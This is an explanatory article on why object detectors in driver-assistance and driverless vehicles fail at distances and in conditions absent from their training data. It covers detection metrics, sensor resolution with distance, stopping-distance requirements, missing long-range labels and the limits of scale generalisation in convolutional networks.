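# How object detectors in vehicles fail at distances and in conditions missing from their training data

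## Object detectors, distance and distribution shift

An object detector is a trained model that takes data from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser beams) and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems and driverless vehicles rely on detectors to find other road users. A detector whose training data includes labelled cars only up to 40 m away can work well in town, but on a fast road the vehicle may be travelling at 60 miles an hour when a car has stopped in its lane 70 m ahead. *Improving Distant 3D Object Detection Using 2D Box Supervision* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical stopping distance at that speed as 73 m, so even a detection at 70 m would typically come too late for the vehicle to stop before reaching the car. The detector may miss the car, place its box at the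 wrong distance or detect it correctly, and testing on cars within 40 m does not show which will happen.

### What a detector outputs and how it learns

A two-dimensional (2D) detector outputs rectangles in the image. A three-dimensional (3D) detector outputs each object's position in metres, along with its length, width, height and heading. A vehicle deciding when to brake needs a 3D detector or another source of distance. The rest of the system can use the confidence score to discard low-scoring boxes, but the score is a poor estimate of the probability that a box is correct. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists confident wrong outputs among the basic problems of neural networks.

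Training starts with people drawing boxes, called labels, around objects in recorded frames. The model predicts boxes for a frame, a loss function measures how far they are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats over the whole dataset many times. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard loss functions give every example the same weight. The distances with the most labels therefore influence the model most. Distances with no labels have no such influence, and training can even teach the model to ignore objects there. If a car at 70 m is visible in a training frame but nobody drew a box around it, an ordinary loss function treats that patch of the frame as empty road.

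### How the scores work

To score a detector, a tester first has to decide which predicted boxes count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. Suppose a car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 1 m too far away. Seen from above, the overlap is 3.5 × 1.8 = 6.3 m² and the union is 9.9 m², so the IoU is 0.64. Corral-Soto, Grandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving LiDAR 3D Object Detection via Range-based Point Cloud Density Optimization*, require an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for cyclists and 0.3 for pedestrians. Under their rule this box fails and counts as two errors, a missed car and a false detection.

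Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If a test set contains ten cars and the detector outputs nine boxes, eight of them correct, its recall is 8/10 and its precision is 8/9.

Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold, so testers usually summarise over all thresholds. They rank the boxes by confidence, go down the list, and note the precision each time a correct box raises the recall. The average precision (AP) is

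AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ,

where Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision after the k-th box. If the one false box in the example stands seventh in the ranking, the first six boxes each contribute 0.1 × 1, the eighth contributes 0.1 × 7/8 and the ninth 0.1 × 8/9, which makes 0.78. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve.) Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the APs over classes, and in some benchmarks over several matching thresholds as well. With APs of 0.78 for cars, 0.60 for pedestrians and 0.54 for cyclists, the mAP is 0.64.

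The choice of IoU threshold can change a detector's score considerably. In *TruckDrive*, a highway dataset recorded from trucks (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), the 2D detector DINO has an mAP of 54.2% at an IoU of 0.50 and 40.3% at 0.75 on the same images.

Suppose that eight of the ten cars in the example were within 40 m and two were farther away, and that the detector found all eight of the nearer cars but missed both of the farther ones. The AP is still 0.78, because the formula does not include distance.

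### What distance does to a camera image

A camera maps the world onto its sensor in proportion. An object of height H at distance d has an image height of

h = f × H / d

pixels, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 2,000, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 85 pixels high at 40 m and 17 pixels high at 200 m. The width shrinks at the same rate, so the area falls with the square of the distance. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, found that a pedestrian's box is on average 0.41 times as wide as it is high, which makes about 3,000 pixels at 40 m and about 120 at 200 m.

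Dollár's team reports that human annotators have difficulty reliably identifying pedestrians less than 30 pixels tall. For thermal cameras, *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) gives a minimum of about 20 pixels as a rule of thumb. With the lens above, these heights correspond to distances of about 113 m and 170 m. Both thresholds are empirical, and performance does not drop abruptly at either. A longer lens increases the distances but narrows the view. In the thermal study, reducing the horizontal field of view from 50° to 32° extended the range for a 1.8 m pedestrian from 69 m to 102 m.

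The relevant focal length is that of the image the model receives. Ghilotti and colleagues report that limited computing power forced them to downsample their 8-megapixel images threefold for camera-based models. If this leaves a third of the pixels along each side, a pedestrian 17 pixels high in the original image is less than 6 pixels high in the model's input.

Distance estimates are also less accurate when an object's image is small. A 3D detector that works from a single camera has to infer distance largely from apparent size, using the formula rearranged as d = f × H / h. An error of one pixel in h then shifts the estimated distance by about d² / (f × H). For the same pedestrian, that is half a metre at 40 m and about 12 m at 200 m. The error grows with the square of the distance while the pedestrian stays the same size, so a box can have the right class and the right outline in the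 image and still not overlap the pedestrian's true position.

### What distance does to a lidar point cloud

A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles and records a point wherever one comes back. An object of width W and height H at distance d fills an angle of roughly W/d radians across and H/d radians up. If neighbouring beams are Δφ apart horizontally and Δω apart vertically, the number of points on the object is about

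N ≈ (W / (d × Δφ)) × (H / (d × Δω)) = W × H / (d² × Δφ × Δω).

The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance d, because the number of scan columns and the number of scan rows that hit the object each fall in proportion to 1/d. An object twice as far away therefore returns a quarter as many points.

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, used measured beam angles to calculate how many beams of an 80-beam roadside lidar fall on a car. They got 43 beams at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m, so the number roughly halves each time the distance doubles. Corral-Soto and colleagues counted the lidar points on each car and found an average of about 2,000 to 5,000 within 10 m, but only 30 to 100 at 40 to 50 m.

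The table applies the two formulas at five distances. The lidar column assumes the main sensor of the Waymo dataset, which has angular steps of about 0.22° horizontally and 0.18° vertically, as listed by Corral-Soto and colleagues. It also assumes that the rear of the car is a flat surface, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, that returns every beam that hits it.

| Distance | Pedestrian's image height (1.7 m tall, f = 2,000) | Distance error from one pixel | Lidar points on a car's rear |
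|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 170 pixels | 0.1 m | 560 |
| 40 m | 85 pixels | 0.5 m | 140 |
| 70 m | 49 pixels | 1.4 m | 46 |
| 100 m | 34 pixels | 2.9 m | 22 |
| 200 m | 17 pixels | 12 m | 6 |

Real cars do not return every beam. In tests for *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021), the front of a car without a licence plate gave a single point between 30 and 50 m, probably because the paint reflected the beams away like a mirror. The rear of a car, with its reflective plate, stayed detectable to 114 m. The number of beams that hit a car also depends on how the sensor spaces them. If the 80 beams of Cui's lidar were spread evenly over the same vertical field, only 14 of them would hit the car at 20 m, instead of 43. The inverse square is a fair guide to how returns from one object decrease with distance from one sensor, but a poor one for comparing different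 objects or different sensors.

### Distribution shift

Write x for the sensor data and y for the correct boxes. Training data comes from some joint distribution P_train(x, y), and the vehicle on the road draws from another, P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

Any joint distribution splits into P(x) × P(y | x), that is, how often each input occurs and what the right answer is for that input. Covariate shift is the case in which only the first factor changes:

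P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x).

The correct box for a car at 70 m is still the one around it, but inputs like that were absent from training or rare. (Terms vary. Ferreira and colleagues call this whole case distributional shift, and use "covariate shift" only for inputs whose look changes while their content does not, such as a street in fog.) The opening example fits the definition only if the training frames contained no distant cars at all. If they contained distant cars without boxes, the second factor differs as well, because the training labels were wrong for those inputs.

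Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it in a way relevant to the model are out-of-distribution. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs still produce errors.

Engineers usually describe driving conditions with terms such as distance, rain, night, pedestrian and motorway, and rarely in terms of pixels. A system's operational design domain (ODD) states such conditions. The standard SAE J3016 defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", and gives environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features as examples. Distance to other road users is not among these examples, but speed and road type imply it because they determine how far ahead the vehicle must detect objects.

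Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of named conditions in the world from the distribution of data that a particular sensor produces under those conditions. Either can change while the other stays nearly the same. Cui and colleagues recorded the same vehicles by day at 28,256 lux and by night at 81 lux, and the median ratio of lidar points between matched frames stayed between 0.98 and 1.04. The same change of light greatly alters a camera image. A sensor's data can also change when the conditions on the road do not. If a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels is replaced by one of 4,000 pixels, a pedestrian at 80 m spans 85 pixels, as a pedestrian at 40 m did before. A 2D detector might benefit from the swap, while a 3D detector that has learned the old relation between size and distance could put the pedestrian at half the true distance.

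A list of conditions covered is therefore weak evidence about the data a model has been trained on. It is still indispensable, because named conditions are the only handle people have on a dataset. They also show how an average score hides a shift. Overall recall is the recall at each distance weighted by how many objects stand there:

R = Σ P(r) × R(r).

Suppose a detector finds 95% of cars within 40 m and 10% of cars farther away. Its recall is 93% on a test set where 2% of cars are beyond 40 m, but falls to 70% on a road where 30% are.

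### Lost information and missing examples

Detectors do worse on distant objects for two reasons. The signal may carry too little information for any model to do well, or it may be good enough but the model never learned from examples like it. A drop in recall with distance does not distinguish between these causes. *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) identifies both in lidar, where distant objects have sparse points and too few labels.

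A simulation isolates the first reason fairly well. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) varied the pixel size of a simulated camera from 1.5 to 6 micrometres and measured car detection at each distance. The distance at which AP fell to 0.50 ranged from 55 m to 110 m. The number of labelled cars at each distance was the same for every camera, so a shortage of distant labels is unlikely to explain the twofold difference.

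The clearest evidence for the second reason comes from removing labels while leaving the sensor alone. When Yang and colleagues removed the 3D labels beyond 40 m from a camera detector's training data, its mAP on cars beyond 40 m dropped from 32.6% to 3.3%, while its mAP on nearer cars hardly changed. Corral-Soto and colleagues instead removed half of the lidar points within 10 m, in both training and testing, and detection at longer distances improved. The distant points were as sparse as before, but the dense nearby objects had less influence on training. The gains were small (their refined method added 1 to 1.6 points of overall mAP on average), but lost information cannot explain them.

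*TruckDrive* shows that long-range labels alone do not ensure accurate 3D detection at long range. Ghilotti and colleagues trained existing models on data with 3D labels out to 400 m, but the camera-based detector Far3D still fell from 35.5% mAP within 50 m to 0.3% between 150 and 250 m. The camera does not explain the whole drop. On the same dataset DINO, which only predicts 2D boxes in the image, kept 43.2% between 150 and 250 m. The two scores measure different tasks, but DINO could not have scored that high if the distant objects were missing from the images. Much of Far3D's difficulty was in estimating distance, which is hard to do from a few pixels, and it also lost some detail in downsampling. A better sensor will not recover information that is lost inside the model.

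Developers can address missing examples with more labelled data at the right distances, or a substitute for it. If the information has been lost, they need a longer lens, a denser lidar, a model that keeps the full resolution, or a slower vehicle. A developer who mistakes lost information for missing examples can spend a year labelling objects that consist of six lidar points, which does not recover the lost information.

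In practice, a thin signal also leads to missing training labels. Cui and colleagues found that they could not reliably place a box on an object with fewer than 40 points, so they sensibly dropped such frames from their benchmark. With the sensor in the table, a car falls below 40 points at about 75 m, and Yang and colleagues report that most driving datasets have 3D labels only to around 70 m. A camera may still capture enough detail at that distance. With the 2,000-pixel lens, the stopped car at 70 m, if it is 1.5 m high, fills 43 pixels of image height, which is more than annotators need to label a pedestrian. If the detector misses the car, the training data is the more likely cause. At 200 m the same car is 15 pixels high, and more labels may not be enough.

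## How far a detector must see, and what a late detection costs

A vehicle can avoid a stationary object by braking only if it detects the object from farther away than its own stopping distance. While the computers process the detection and the brakes build up pressure, the vehicle keeps travelling at full speed. Then it slows down. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a constant deceleration a, the required range is

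R = v × t + v² / (2a).

The second term is the braking distance: the vehicle takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed during that time is v/2.

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the required range is about 21 m at 50 km/h and 69 m at 100 km/h. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) it is 111 m, made up of 18 m travelled during the reaction time and 93 m of braking. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the braking distance at 130 km/h grows to 163 m and the required range to 181 m.

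These inputs are assumptions, and modest changes to them noticeably change the stopping distance. At 60 miles an hour they give 65 m, less than the 73 m that Yang and colleagues quote. A reaction time of 0.67 s and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² would account for the difference. The formula also assumes the vehicle stops with its bumper touching the object, so a real requirement needs a safety margin.

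### The time it takes to confirm an object

Vehicles rarely brake hard for a single detection. A tracker, the software that links detections from successive frames into one object, usually waits for several of them before it reports the object to the planner, which decides how the vehicle moves. If the sensor delivers ten frames a second and the tracker requires three detections in a row, the third comes at least 0.2 s after the first. At 130 km/h the vehicle travels another 7 m in that time, so the detector has to first detect the object at 118 m.

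The delay is longer if the detector sometimes misses the object. If it finds the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the average number of frames until n detections in a row is

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ × (1 − p)).

For n = 3 this is 3.3 frames at p = 0.95 and 14 frames at p = 0.5. Fourteen frames span 1.3 s, in which the vehicle covers 47 m. A recall of 50% at some distance therefore does not mean that the vehicle reacts there half the time. In practice, misses tend to repeat because consecutive frames show almost the same view of an object. The tracker therefore confirms some objects quickly and others much later than the average. Requiring only three detections in five frames shortens the wait but lets more false objects through.

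### Moving objects and heavy vehicles

For a vehicle ahead that keeps a steady speed u, v in the formula becomes v − u. A car doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h needs 21 m, the same distance it would need for a stationary object if the car were doing 50 km/h. If the lorry brakes as hard as the car can, the car needs 76 m, which is its own stopping distance minus the lorry's braking distance.

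A detector must see oncoming cars from much farther away than stationary obstacles. A car at 100 km/h takes about 4.5 s and 69 m to stop, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 124 m in that time. If the cars start less than 193 m apart and the oncoming driver does not react, they meet before the first car has stopped.

Heavy trucks brake less hard than cars. Ghilotti and colleagues state that a fully loaded truck needs 150 to 200 m or more to stop from 120 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, those distances imply decelerations of about 4.2 and 3.0 m/s². A perception range of 80 m gives the truck 2.4 s before it reaches the object, and 100 m gives it 3.0 s. Ghilotti and colleagues say that sensing and planning delays use up all of this time, which seems too pessimistic because it would take a reaction time five or six times the one assumed here. The truck still cannot stop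 in time, and even at the higher deceleration, it hits a stationary vehicle detected at 80 m at about 87 km/h.

Foucard, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *SpotNet*, give the stopping distance of a truck loaded to 80,000 lb (36 tonnes) as nearly 230 m on wet or icy roads. They argue that a truck should detect objects well beyond that distance, because truck drivers respond to things much farther ahead, for example by changing lanes early to pass a broken-down vehicle on the shoulder. An early lane change is often not immediately necessary for safety, but it makes a later emergency less likely. A detector must therefore cover at least the stopping distance, and more if the ride is to be comfortable.

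### The ranges that vehicle rules imply

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which sets requirements for automatic emergency braking, the function that brakes when the driver does not. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for an imminent collision with a vehicle and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian.

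On a dry road, a car travelling at 62 mph needs 69 m to avoid a stationary vehicle ahead. Stopping for a pedestrian from 45 mph takes 39 m. Stopping from 90 mph would take 136 m, but at that speed the rule requires only that the system brake, not that it avoid a collision, so a system that starts to brake at 60 m would comply. The 90 mph figure therefore implies no particular detection range.

The compliance date for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move it to 1 September 2031 and to give small manufacturers until 2032. The headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that the change is final, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA also reports in the release that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at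 high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The carmakers' association is suing to block the rule and calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and the human does not have to watch the road. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Under the dry-road assumptions, the required range rises from 28 m to 111 m, so a detector that was adequate for the original limit could have too little range for the new one.

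NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to measure a driverless car's stopping distance from the moment its computer sends the braking command, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. That makes sense for testing brakes, but it leaves out the distance the car covers before the command, so a car can pass even if its detector finds objects far too late.

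### What a late detection costs

Suppose the vehicle first detects a stationary object at a distance d, which is shorter than R. It travels v × t before the brakes act and has d − v × t left in which to slow down. The speed at impact is

v_impact = √(v² − 2a × (d − v × t)) = √(2a × (R − d)),

as long as the brakes act before the vehicle arrives. At 130 km/h on a dry road, with the object first detected at 60 m, the shortfall R − d is 51 m and the vehicle hits the object at 96 km/h. It has lost about a quarter of its speed and still carries 55% of its kinetic energy.

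| Object first detected at | Impact speed, dry road (7 m/s²) | Impact speed, wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | stops in time | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 45 km/h | 92 km/h |
| 80 m | 75 km/h | 102 km/h |
| 60 m | 96 km/h | 112 km/h |
| 40 m | 114 km/h | 121 km/h |

*Initial speed 130 km/h, reaction time 0.5 s, no time for confirmation.*

The right-hand form of the equation shows that, for a given deceleration, the impact speed depends only on how many metres the detection range falls short. On a dry road, a shortfall of 1 m means an impact at 13 km/h, 5 m means 30 km/h and 10 m means 43 km/h. The first missing metres add the most to the impact speed because a braking vehicle loses more speed per metre as it slows. If a detector finds cars at 100 m when the vehicle needs 111 m, it has 90% of the required range, but the vehicle still crashes at 45 km/h.

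### From the detector's error to the vehicle's behaviour

If the detector never finds an object, the planner treats the space as free and the vehicle hits the object without slowing down, unless another sensor detects it or the driver intervenes. The table shows the impact speeds when detection is late.

Flickering, where the detector finds an object in some frames and loses it in others, delays the reaction if it happens before the tracker has confirmed the object, as calculated above. After confirmation, the tracker can bridge a gap by predicting where the object should be, so a single missed frame may do no harm. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, make this point but add that the prediction depends on the object's estimated motion, and a wrong estimate can cause a collision even if every box was placed safely. For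 example, if the distance error changes by 1 m between two frames 0.1 s apart, a stationary car seems to move at 10 m/s. Trackers smooth such jumps over many frames, which also takes time.

If a detector places a box too far away, the vehicle brakes late by about the size of the error. With the camera in the earlier table, an error of one pixel misplaces a pedestrian at 100 m by about 3 m, and braking 3 m late on a dry road with no margin leads to an impact at 23 km/h. If the box is too near, the vehicle brakes early or harder than it needs to. Sideways errors can matter more. An error of 1° in direction moves a box at 100 m sideways by 1.7 m, about half the width of a lane, which is enough to make a car stopped ahead appear to be in the next lane or a parked car appear to be in the vehicle's path.

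False detections can make a vehicle brake when nothing is in its way. The tracker removes a false box that appears in only one frame, but not one that recurs because a shadow or a guardrail looks like an obstacle in every frame. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking press, describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in 2023 after 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks braking automatically with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. The complaints don't establish whether a learned detector, a radar or a later part of the system caused the braking.

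Full braking on a fast road is itself hazardous. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 s to react cannot stop in time if both vehicles brake equally hard. This hazard limits how far a developer can lower the detector's confidence threshold to find more distant objects, because a lower threshold also produces more false detections, which can trigger unnecessary braking.

### Harmless errors and very near objects

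Many detection errors don't change the vehicle's path. The detector can miss a parked car behind a barrier or a car ahead that is pulling away. It can also misclassify a van as a lorry if the planner would avoid both in the same way. At 50 km/h, missing a car 100 m ahead does no harm yet, because the vehicle still has almost 80 m in which to detect it.

Whether an error is harmless depends on what the vehicle does next. A missed car in the neighbouring lane has no effect until the vehicle is about to change lanes, when the same error can be fatal. Anyone judging an error from a single frame therefore has to assume what the vehicle will do next.

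Meeting a long range requirement does not protect against objects that first appear at shorter distances. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 10 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car needs 21 m to stop, so it will hit the pedestrian at 44 km/h even if it reacts to the first frame. Waiting 0.2 s for the tracker to confirm the detection raises the impact speed to almost 50 km/h. Developers therefore often want the vehicle to require less evidence before responding to near objects than to far ones.

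Near objects are also hard to recognise, because the edge of the image cuts them off. The main cameras of *TruckDrive* have a field of view of 52.8° by 28.9°. At 3 m, that covers an area 3.0 m wide and 1.5 m high, too small to fit a standing adult or a car seen from the side. The detector gets plenty of pixels, but they show only a torso or a door, which is also unfamiliar if its training images mostly showed whole people and whole cars. A vehicle pulling away from a standstill needs only a couple of metres of range, but it must be able to detect objects throughout that distance. Ghilotti's team fitted three short-range lidars to the truck to cover blind spots and objects very close to it.

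### Scores that weight errors by their consequences

Ordinary recall and AP count a missed car on a collision course the same as one driving away. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose to weight each object by its criticality. They compute three quantities: the object's current distance from the vehicle, the closest distance at which the two would pass if both kept their present velocity, and the time until then. Each quantity x is turned into a weight

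κ = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²),

where Z is a limit beyond which the quantity no longer counts. The combined weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) × (1 − κ_passing) × (1 − κ_time),

so an object gets full weight if any one of the three is at its maximum. In one frame, with limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s, a camera-based detector missed two cars close to the vehicle, with weights of 0.98 and 0.89. Other cars that it missed, beyond 30 m and not on a collision course, had a weight of zero.

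A weighted recall then measures how much of the total criticality the detector found, and a weighted precision penalises false objects more if they would cause braking. Ceccarelli and Montecchi scored nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking of the detectors differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations when a predicted box had to lie within 0.5 m of the true position to count, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 m. This is good evidence that the choice of score can change which detector a developer picks, but weaker evidence that the ordinary ranking is wrong, since many of the 1,500 combinations would suit no real vehicle.

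The weighting can make matters worse for a detector that fails at long range. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that counting only cars within 25 m raised the scores, because many of the missed cars were farther away. The nuScenes evaluation also leaves out every object beyond 50 m, which is less than half the range required at 130 km/h.

Because the score assumes constant velocity, it can give no weight to a car in the vehicle's lane on a bend. Suppose the limits are 25 m, 5 m and 2 s, the setting that gave two of the detectors their highest scores, and a vehicle doing 100 km/h has a stopped car in its lane 100 m ahead. On a straight road, the vehicle's predicted path meets the stopped car, which has a weight of 1. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the predicted path is still straight and misses the car by 10 m, and all three weights are zero. If the road is wet, the vehicle needs 110 m to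 stop, so the score gives no weight to a car that the vehicle is already too close to avoid by braking.

Liao and colleagues weight the position of the box instead. They require a box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to lie no farther away than the object does. They assume that the planner will then react at least as safely as it would to the true position. This is reasonable if the planner only brakes for whatever is in front of it, but less reasonable if it might swerve or if a lorry is close behind. A detector could meet the requirement by placing every box right in front of the bumper, so they intend the score to be used alongside ordinary accuracy.

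The graded version of the score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers, in the camera view and from above, by the ratio of true to predicted distance, capped at 1. On nuScenes, the more accurate detectors did not always have better safety scores. Liao and colleagues also trained a camera-based detector with a loss function that rewarded coverage, and its safety score was much higher at similar accuracy. They tested only single frames and leave open whether this detector would make a vehicle safer. Their derivation also assumes as many predicted boxes as real objects, so it leaves out missed objects, which are the most dangerous error.

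The distance ratio also understates the danger of errors at long range. A box placed 1 m too far away lowers the ratio by about 9% for an object at 10 m, but by only 1% at 100 m. If the vehicle needs the full distance to stop, braking 1 m late means hitting the object at 13 km/h in both cases.

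## Why a detector fails at distances it was not trained on

A detector trained only on labels within 40 m may miss or misplace a car at 70 m, even if the sensor captures the car in enough detail. This can happen for several unrelated reasons. Each affects the detector's output differently, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### Unlabelled objects count as background

Most detectors compute a score at every position of a regular grid laid over the image or the lidar map. During training, a position that falls on a labelled car gets the target y = 1. Every other position gets y = 0, which means background. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a position with score p contributes

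L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and the gradient of L with respect to the raw output behind that score is p − y. An empty stretch of road with a score of 0.01 therefore hardly changes the model. A clearly visible car without a label may score 0.8 because it resembles the labelled cars, and its gradient is 80 times as large. The optimiser lowers the score of that car and of whatever looks like it. Focal loss, a common variant, typically also multiplies the loss of each background position by p² to concentrate training on difficult examples, which makes the unlabelled car count for even more.

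Annotators often label only some of the distant objects. Suppose they labelled a share q of the cars at some distance, and nothing in the detector's input predicts which ones. If the detector gives each of these cars a score p, its average loss on them is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. If 30% of the cars were labelled, a well-trained detector gives every car at that distance a score of about 0.3, and a confidence threshold of 0.5 removes them all. If none were labelled, the best score is zero.

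Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022), in *Far3Det*, inspected 50 random frames from each of three public driving datasets, KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes, and found many missing labels beyond 50 m in all of them. Only 38 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes had nearly complete labels for distant objects. Default software settings can remove more labels. The software they used discarded boxes with fewer than five lidar points, and they had to lower this minimum to one. If a filter deletes a box but leaves the object in the image or the point cloud, the object counts as background in training.

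It is less clear how strongly missing labels teach a detector to ignore distant objects. Gupta's team trained detectors on nuScenes with its patchy labels out to 80 m, and the detectors still output boxes around some unlabelled distant cars. In Yang's experiment, the score beyond 40 m collapsed without the distant labels, but the model may have either learned to ignore distant cars or never learned to recognise them. A developer can tell which happened by training a second model whose loss skips the regions beyond the last label. If the second model finds more distant cars, the first had learned to suppress them.

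A detector with this failure typically stops detecting cars near the distance where its training labels stop, even when the cars fill plenty of pixels. If the labels are patchy, the detector may still output low-scoring boxes for the cars it seems to miss.

### Convolution and object size

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. The weights are the same everywhere, so a pattern that the network learned on the left of the image also produces a response on the right. However, the response changes with the pattern's size. For example, a one-dimensional filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) has a peak response of 2 to a one-pixel-wide strip of brightness 1 on a black background, wherever the strip lies. If the strip is two pixels wide, the peak response is 1. If it is half a pixel wide, the pixel containing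 it has half the brightness, and the peak response is again 1.

Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Just a Matter of Scale?*, put this formally. Write f for the image, w for the filter, ∗ for convolution and T for a transformation of the image. For a shift,

T(f) ∗ w = T(f ∗ w),

so shifting the image simply shifts the response. For a change of size the two sides differ. The network needs other filters for other sizes, and it can only learn them from examples of those sizes.

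*Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021) reports the most direct test of how a network performs on sizes it was not trained on. Jansson and Lindeberg resized MNIST's handwritten digits to between half and eight times their original size and placed them in images of 112 × 112 pixels. For a camera at a fixed focal length, halving the size corresponds to doubling the distance. Their standard network had eight convolutional layers, enough to cover even large digits. They trained it on 50,000 images, tested it on 10,000, and averaged the results over three random starting points.

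When all the training digits had the same size, accuracy fell steeply once the test digits were more than about 1.4 times larger or smaller. Jansson and Lindeberg then tested whether training a network on a range of sizes would help it recognise digits outside that range. They trained one version on digits spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over sizes 1 to 2 and another over sizes 2 to 4, and tested both on sizes from 1/2 to 8. Each recognised digits well across its own training range. Outside that range, neither did better than networks trained on a single size, so training on sizes 1 to 2 did not help the network recognise digits at size 4.

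| Network | Training sizes | Accuracy at sizes 1/2–1 | Sizes 1–4 | Sizes 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 88.3% | 50.8% | 11.9% |
| Standard | 2 | 27.9% | 79.9% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 4 | 11.5% | 54.4% | 82.6% |
| Standard | 1 to 4 | 88.2% | 99.1% | 74.0% |
| FovMax | 4 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| FovConc | 4 | 2.6% | 50.2% | 82.4% |

*Average accuracy over each band of test sizes, from Jansson and Lindeberg. Guessing gives about 10%. Above size 4, parts of the digit may lie outside the image.*

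The network trained on digits of sizes 1 to 4 was no better on digits below size 1 than the one trained on size 1 alone. For a vehicle, this would mean that adding more labelled cars at 10 to 30 m does not help the detector find cars beyond 40 m.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about a driving detector, because digits on a plain background are much simpler than cars in traffic and the network had only about 90,000 parameters. The pattern is stronger evidence because it follows from how convolution works.

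### Networks built to handle new sizes

The last two rows of the table show networks that process several resized copies of the image with the same weights. Jansson and Lindeberg call each copy, together with the network that processes it, a scale channel. For each class, FovMax takes the highest output over the channels. If a digit shrinks by half, a channel that enlarges the image twice as much produces the response that the original channel produced before, so the maximum stays the same. Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) had already proved in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* that the maximum stays exactly the same with an unlimited range of channels. With 17 channels, it stayed almost exactly the same. Trained only on size 4, FovMax still recognised 99% of digits between sizes 1/2 and 1, where the standard network's accuracy was close to chance.

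FovConc also shares weights across its channels, but a further layer learns how to combine their outputs. This network did no better than the standard one. When every training digit has size 4, the weights that layer gives to the channels suited to smaller digits have almost no effect on the training error, so they can take any value. A network with the means to process small objects therefore still needs a design that forces it to treat them like large ones, or training data that includes them.

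Later studies have moved from digits to photographs, with mixed results. Altstidl's team compared nine networks, most designed to handle changes in size, on emojis, digits, traffic signs and objects in aerial images. The objects were 17 to 64 pixels across. In three of the four test set-ups, the networks trained on a third of the sizes and had to recognise objects at the other sizes. Several improved on standard convolution, but none kept its accuracy over large differences in size.

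*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for existing networks that handles objects whose sizes change by different amounts within one image, as happens when they are at different distances. The add-on improves consistency across sizes, which is a more modest goal than keeping performance constant at sizes absent from training.

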